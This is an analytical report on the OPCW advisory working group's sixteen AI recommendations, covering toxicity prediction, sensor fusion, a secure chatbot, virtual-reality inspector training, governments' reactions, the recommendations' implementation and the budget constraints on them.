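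Balanced accuracy is the average of the rate at which the software correctly identifies toxic chemicals and the rate at which it correctly identifies harmless ones. Reproducibility is how well repeated experiments agree. Because these are different measures, the comparison does not show that a prediction is more reliable than an experiment. Inspectors also need to know what amount of a substance is dangerous, which they cannot learn from a label of "toxic". A method based on similarity is least dependable for chemicals unlike any that scientists have tested, and those are the chemicals with which the OPCW would most need help.

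Subgroup 3 cites five studies by its leader, Jeong, and his colleagues. One predicts the toxicity and vapour pressure of possible members of the Novichok family of nerve agents. This self-citation is unsurprising because few researchers publish on such substances, but it adds to the case for independent tests.

### Combining detectors

A harmless vapour can trigger a false alarm in a single detector. Sensor fusion reduces such errors by combining data from several instruments, ideally ones that measure different properties. Software can merge the raw signals, merge selected features of each signal, or analyse each instrument's data separately and then weigh the results together. One instrument's reading can also narrow another's search. In one portable analyser, when an infrared reading points to a chlorinated compound, the second instrument searches only for chlorinated compounds.

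To illustrate the value of a second detector, suppose that two detectors each catch 90% of chemical releases and each give a false alarm in 5% of checks without a release, and that 1% of checks involve a real release.

In 10,000 checks there would be 100 releases. The first detector would sound for 90 of them, but also in 495 of the 9,900 harmless checks, so if only its result were known, an alarm would mean about a 15% chance of a release. If the detectors err independently, both would sound for 81 releases and in about 25 harmless checks, so two alarms would mean about a 77% chance. If one sounded and the other did not, the chance would be only about 2%.

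Waiting for both alarms would mean missing 19 of the 100 releases, compared with ten for one detector. One alarm may be reason enough for a team on the ground to put on masks, but even two are only a reason to take a sample before making an official finding.

The 77% figure also assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes. If a cleaning product that sets off the first detector has a 50% chance of also setting off the second, both would go off in about 248 harmless checks, and two alarms would mean only about a 25% chance of a release. If the same vapours always set off both, the second alarm would add almost no information.

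Heat, humidity or dust can disturb two different instruments at once, so the members go too far when they write that instruments measuring different properties have uncorrelated failures. They also describe software that weights each sensor's readings according to the weather, which would help with this problem.

Several of the cited successes of fusion come from other fields, including lung cancer diagnosis and fire detection. A more relevant example is EU-SENSE, a European project that combined fixed and mobile chemical sensors to estimate the probability of a threat. Under Recommendation 9, the Secretariat would therefore evaluate how useful fusion is before relying on it.

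### The AI Research Challenge

The OPCW had begun to pay for research of its own before the working group first met. In July 2024 it launched the AI Research Challenge, which offered four teams up to €65,000 each for a year's work. OPCW (2024) limited the competition to projects on carrying out the Convention and excluded its internal business processes. Suggested subjects ranged from medical treatments to the use of public data to check reports of chemical attacks. The four winning projects all concern the identification of chemicals or forensics:

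- The University of Alberta in Canada worked on *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), which should produce a reference library covering known and unknown agents.
- The Dutch research organisation TNO took on *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025). Its models would also extract clues to where a substance came from.
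- The Korea Military Academy's project was *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025), for use in chemical analysis and in planning field missions. Organophosphorus compounds include the main nerve agents.
- Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory proposed *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025) to find distinctive chemical signatures in mass spectra, so that analysts can compare samples of warfare agents.

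The teams were due to report by the end of 2025, but the final report of March 2026 still describes their findings as forthcoming. The OPCW does not appear to have published any, so the Challenge shows what the OPCW wants from AI but not yet whether the methods work.

Jeong took part in the Challenge while serving on the SAB, and his subgroup later recommended that the Secretariat draw on the Challenge's results. OPCW staff and SAB members judged the entries, so reviewers from outside both bodies would be better placed to assess what the projects achieved.

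### A chatbot and the people to run it

In Recommendation 13, the working group proposed a secure chatbot on an air-gapped system, similar to the IAEA's ChatSG. Staff would use it to translate and summarise documents or draft emails, and would check its output before relying on it. Inspectors could ask it how a device works or what to expect at a particular kind of plant. This could be valuable at the OPCW, where experienced inspectors leave and new ones arrive every year because of limits on how long staff may serve. But an inspector at a distant factory cannot connect to an isolated computer in The Hague, and the final report does not explain how the chatbot would work in the field. Inspectors might be able to carry a copy on a secure laptop.

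The Secretariat would need specialists for all these systems, and in Recommendation 10 the working group asks it to seek data scientists and software engineers. The members also suggest advanced training for about five to ten of the OPCW's existing experts, who could spot results that make no chemical sense. A subgroup of the SAB's separate working group on chemical forensics had also wanted statisticians and data scientists in the Secretariat, to help match samples (OPCW, 2025).

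The working group does not say how many people to hire or what they would cost. It notes that similar systems elsewhere needed a large initial investment, and an air-gapped system adds the cost of running models in-house. Without estimates, States Parties cannot tell whether the declaration system would pay for itself or take money from inspections.

Some of the organisational argument also relies on weak sources. The justification for the new posts draws heavily on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and cites benefits, such as "high performer status", that mean little for a treaty body. A claim that good data management cuts preparation time by about 75% comes from Precisely, a company that sells data-management software, and concerns financial firms. Other claims rely on an IBM explainer and a Medium blog post. The case for hiring specialists does not need these sources, because the OPCW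 cannot judge a vendor's product without people who understand it, and the IAEA's experience is more relevant to its needs than a bank's.

### Training with simulated sites

Subgroup 4 concentrated on extended reality, which covers fully virtual scenes and digital images overlaid on real surroundings. Under Recommendation 11, the Secretariat would use it to train inspectors and other operational staff. A team could rehearse an inspection of an abandoned plant, repeat it at night or in bad weather, and face a leak that the instructor adds midway. AI could control the virtual characters trainees meet. In one system from the University of Vienna and the Italian non-profit Fondazione SAFE, a simulated witness may give wrong answers if the trainee's questions are aggressive.

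Andrea D'Angelo of SAFE told the group that its largest system can train up to 20 people at once. An Italian military school already uses the product of an earlier European virtual reality project. These examples show that the technology works well enough for training organisations to adopt it, but not whether trainees perform better on a real mission. SAFE helped develop a training mask that members tried in September, so the Secretariat should compare SAFE's products with others before buying.

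Recommendation 12 extends simulation to whole chemical plants and accidents, and to training robots and drones. According to the OPCW, an expert at the June 2025 workshop in Shanghai presented robots that patrol industrial sites around the clock and can replace people in dangerous work.

Virtual training has limits. Headsets make some people sick, and the members want to ensure this does not harm anyone's career. Systems that record heart rate, eye movements and decisions create sensitive data, so they should be able to run offline. A more basic problem is that a headset does not reproduce the heat, weight and restricted movement of protective equipment. Trainees who can restart a scenario after every mistake may also treat it as a game or become overconfident.

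The members want trainees to use real masks and detectors within simulations, and to keep practising skills such as sampling and decontamination by hand. They also insist on keeping live-agent training, in which inspectors handle actual chemical warfare agents under controlled conditions. It is the only training in which trainees have to trust their equipment and follow the procedures when a mistake could injure them.

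## How the report reached the Executive Council and what followed, March to December 2026

The OPCW published the working group's report before the SAB had formally adopted it. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* web page lists the document as SAB/REP/1/26, dated 3 March 2026. A week later, in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026, EC-111/DG.15), Arias told the Council's 111th session that the report was online but still needed the SAB's adoption and then his own endorsement. He said he wanted States Parties to have it as a basis for discussion.

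On 11 March the OPCW announced a "landmark report" in a press release, which appears in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents*. At that stage the working group's members backed the 16 recommendations, but the SAB and the Director-General had not yet done so. The April briefing slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif summarise each recommendation but give no costs, dates or order of priority.

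The SAB's next chance to adopt the report was its 40th session, which OPCW (2025) listed for 5 to 8 May 2026. No record of the board's decision or of a written response from Director-General Arias has been found. The Director-General normally sends the Council a response to each SAB session. For the April 2025 session, the OPCW issued one in June as EC-109/DG.12. The responses on the OPCW's list since 2012 came between four weeks and just over three months after the board's reports. On that pattern, a response to the May session would have come between June and August. Arias left office in July, so the task may have passed to his successor.

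### What the Council did in March

The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (EC-111/4, 2026) records that the Secretariat "briefed" the Council on the two working groups then finishing their work, on AI and on chemical forensics, and that 18 delegations made statements. It records nothing further under that item, such as a commitment by the Council.

The Council noted Arias's opening statement, which mentions the AI report, but it did not note the report itself or make any decision about it. Elsewhere in the same document, the Council "considered and noted" a paper on terrorism, which means that it formally acknowledged the paper without necessarily agreeing with it. It also decided to appoint an American to its financial advisory body.

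In March, the Council neither endorsed nor rejected the recommendations, and it gave the Secretariat no instructions or money to carry them out. The Secretariat can still do some of the work on its own authority, such as keeping a list of software vendors, which needs little more than staff time. But States Parties would have to pay for a new declarations system.

The Council met again in July for its 112th session (QNA, *Qatar Affirms Commitment to Supporting OPCW Efforts to Enhance International Peace, Security*). The annual conference of States Parties was due in November. Member states could have acted on the report at either meeting.

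### What governments said

Delegations spoke just over a week after the date on the report, so their statements were first reactions. The speakers came from Africa, Asia, Europe and the United States, but no Latin American or Caribbean country spoke on the item.

Germany was among the most enthusiastic. *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (Korczynski, 2026) called the recommendations well balanced and said that Germany looked forward to concrete steps by the Secretariat. Korczynski saw particular value in using AI to search the OPCW's own data and public information for patterns that people might miss. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) also welcomed the report and offered further voluntary funding. Ukraine (2026) commended the group, and *Intervention by Mr. Md Hasan Abdullah Towhid* (Towhid, 2026) conveyed Bangladesh's appreciation.

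India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among States Parties to examine them. It wanted any use of AI to keep people in charge and data secure, and it asked for a discussion of what the proposals would cost and how they would affect the Secretariat's structure and priorities.

The working group's plans for an isolated network and expert checks partly address this. India's concern about security is still well founded, because Arias told the same session that the OPCW had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since October, as well as an advanced malware campaign. India's question about cost remains unanswered.

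Algeria argued in *Statement on behalf of H.E Salima Abdelhak* (Abdelhak, 2026) that the benefits of AI belong primarily under Article XI, the part of the Convention on international cooperation in peaceful chemistry. On this view, training and assistance for States Parties would come first. Germany's examples, by contrast, concerned the Secretariat's own analysis. The two aims are compatible, but they would compete for the same staff and money, and the working group did not rank its recommendations.

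China (2026) commended the Secretariat's attention to AI and called for open discussion with broad participation. The European Union also wanted all States Parties to take part, along with outside experts and civil society. Support for more discussion was therefore wider than support for any particular proposal.

### A criticism from outside the OPCW

Onzila Aziz, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies Sindh in Pakistan, wants the Convention changed to cover AI design and synthesis tools as well as chemicals. In *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, published in Modern Diplomacy, she argues that AI can help people design and make chemical weapons faster than the OPCW can regulate them. Her article refers to a 2025 report by the SAB, so she was probably responding to the group's meeting summaries rather than to the final report.

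Her main example is the Novichok nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Britain in March 2018. She writes that States Parties took almost 17 months to add such agents to the Schedules. In fact the new entries took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, which strengthens her point.

Arias partly answered this in his opening statement, though he was discussing another case. Five European governments had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Arias wrote to them that the Convention bans such use of a toxin, whatever its origin or method of production. The same reasoning would cover a molecule designed by AI.

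That settles whether such a weapon is legal, but Aziz is mainly concerned with how long it takes to bring a new chemical under declaration and inspection. Updating the Schedules faster would address this delay more directly than regulating software. Regulation would be slow because States Parties would have to agree to extend the treaty, and inspectors would then need a way to check computer models that anyone can copy.

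### Continued monitoring and outside contacts

The working group expected its findings to go out of date quickly, and wrote that no single assessment with a fixed end date could be enough. In Recommendation 1, it asked the OPCW to keep monitoring AI and suggested periodic reviews by Secretariat staff, meetings of outside experts, SAB focus groups, or some combination of these.

None of these options renews the working group itself. Its mandate ended on 31 December 2025, and the OPCW does not appear to have extended it or created a successor.

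Staff reviews would be the easiest to repeat, but the Secretariat has few people to do them. An expert meeting like the one in April 2024 is quick to arrange but assesses only a single moment. A focus group that met regularly could compare each assessment with the last, which would help show how fast a barrier is falling. But only three of the working group's 15 members also sat on the SAB, so the board would have to invite the others back to keep their expertise.

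The Secretariat already has a tool that could help, an AI-supported platform that scans scientific publications, patents and news for technological trends. The OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology introduced it in 2025 to find equipment that might be useful to the OPCW and worth testing. The platform could also flag a new synthesis planner, but someone would still have to work out what the planner meant for the Convention.

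Under Recommendation 3, the Secretariat would strengthen its ties with other organisations, including United Nations bodies, non-governmental organisations and groups that work on AI ethics and safety. The working group expects these ties to keep the OPCW informed and help it spot matters that need attention. India offered the Trusted AI Commons as a possible partner. This is a voluntary repository of resources for responsible AI that several States Parties endorsed at a summit in India in February 2026. India also said that adding AI ethics to the OPCW's education and outreach would need wider deliberation among States Parties, so this fairly modest recommendation could still lead to negotiation.

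Non-governmental organisations already have some access to the OPCW. AiXist Consortium addressed the November 2025 Conference of the States Parties and listed the working group among the initiatives that had increased attention to AI. The recommendation does not specify whether such organisations would help shape the OPCW's work or only exchange information with it.

### Training and pairing States Parties

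Recommendations 15 and 16 are for States Parties. Under Recommendation 15, the Secretariat would create a training programme on what current AI can do, how to recognise deliberate or accidental misuse, and how to use AI safely in chemical research and production. It would also teach governments to organise and protect their data, and promote AI-supported simulation for chemical safety and emergency response.

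The data training could matter most to the OPCW. It can help a government keep orderly records of its chemical plants and submit better declarations, whatever software the Secretariat uses to read them, but it cannot replace a missing national law.

The OPCW held its first workshop of this kind in Shanghai in June 2025, before the recommendation. China (2025) reported nearly 50 participants, 80% of them from the Global South. The OPCW counted fewer, perhaps because China included organisers and speakers. AI was also among the priorities at the November 2025 annual meeting of National Authorities, the government offices that carry out the Convention in each country. More than 200 delegates from 141 countries attended. These events show that there is an audience for training, but they do not amount to a training programme.

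Recommendation 16 proposes "twinning", in which a State Party with advanced AI capabilities works with one that is still developing them. If a country's national authority wanted to search its import records for unusual purchases of precursors, for example, its partner could help it clean the records, choose software and train staff to check the results. The Secretariat would match the two countries and support the exchange.

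The Secretariat cannot make any country take part. It needs advanced countries to volunteer experts, and other countries to trust a foreign government with some knowledge of how they monitor their chemical industry. A partner might also favour its own companies' products. Training on artificial records would avoid much of the risk of exposing that knowledge, and the Secretariat could deal with favouritism by publishing common requirements for software. The working group does not discuss either risk.

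### What had begun by spring 2026

Work related to half of the recommendations was under way or planned by the time the Council met.

| Status | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Begun | 1: continued monitoring | The platform that scans for technological trends |
| Begun | 3: outside engagement | The Rabat conference in 2024 and the Shanghai meetings in 2025 |
| Begun | 9: chemical detection and identification | The AI Research Challenge, whose final report the European Union was still awaiting in March |
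| Begun | 10: hiring AI specialists | A new post of AI Advisor |
| Begun | 11: extended reality training | Virtual reality modules and equipment in inspection operations |
| Begun | 14: mapping possible threats | AI Research Challenge projects on toxic compounds and their properties |
| Begun | 15: training for States Parties | The Shanghai workshop and the National Authorities' meeting |
| Planned | 8: AI in verification | A workshop on drones, including their use in monitoring and verification |
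| No public sign of action | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 12, 13 and 16 | None |

Nearly all of the work in the first two groups started before the report appeared, so it is less impressive than it looks. The AI Advisor post is the closest thing to a direct result, but the decision to create it probably came before the report too, since Germany welcomed the post on 11 March, eight days after the report's date. According to the OPCW, the SAB had already urged the Secretariat in April 2025 to recruit people with expertise in emerging technologies. A single adviser also falls well short of the data scientists and software engineers the working group had in mind.

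The most important gap is Recommendation 7, the system for processing declarations, and the need for such tools is growing. In January 2026 Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes of documents, totalling more than 50,000 pages. Staff have scanned all of them, and experts are analysing them. The working group designed its system for declarations, but software that can translate and search scanned papers would also help with the Syrian documents.

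### Money and a new Director-General

The report arrived at a bad time for new spending. In 2025, late payments by States Parties forced the OPCW to withdraw €3.0 million from its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, and it narrowly avoided a second withdrawal in November. In March 2026, Arias asked countries that had not paid their 2026 contributions to do so as soon as possible. He also warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries might prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, up from 200 the year before.

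States Parties had approved the budget for 2026 and 2027 by December 2025. It may include AI projects the Secretariat had already planned, but it could not include any added in response to the final recommendations. To fund work on those recommendations before the next budget, the Secretariat would have to move money from other work, persuade States Parties to revise the budget or rely on voluntary contributions.

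Donors have so far had other priorities. The Sussex Harvard catalogue lists 13 announcements of voluntary contributions between early December 2025 and 9 March 2026. Eight headlines mention Syria and none mentions AI, though a general contribution could still pay for AI work. The European Union's offer is therefore valuable, particularly for workshops or a pilot project, but it is less suited to permanent staff, whose salaries continue after a grant ends.

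Despite its tight budget, the OPCW has found €6 million for physical security at its headquarters. Most of it comes from past cash surpluses, and the Netherlands has pledged €1 million. The Secretariat could seek similar one-off funding for the declaration system, but it would first need a cost estimate.

Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat and the first woman to lead the OPCW, is now responsible for those choices. States Parties appointed her in November 2025, and China Daily gave 25 July 2026 as the start of her four-year term. On the day she took office, Okaz reported that the OPCW faced calls to expand its technical capacity and its help for developing countries.

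In a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Names New Director-General* (2026), Dallafior said that upholding the norm against chemical weapons was of the highest importance and required investigating all credible allegations of their use. She does not appear to have said publicly what she intends to do about AI. If Arias did not endorse the working group's report before he left, it is now up to her whether to endorse it.
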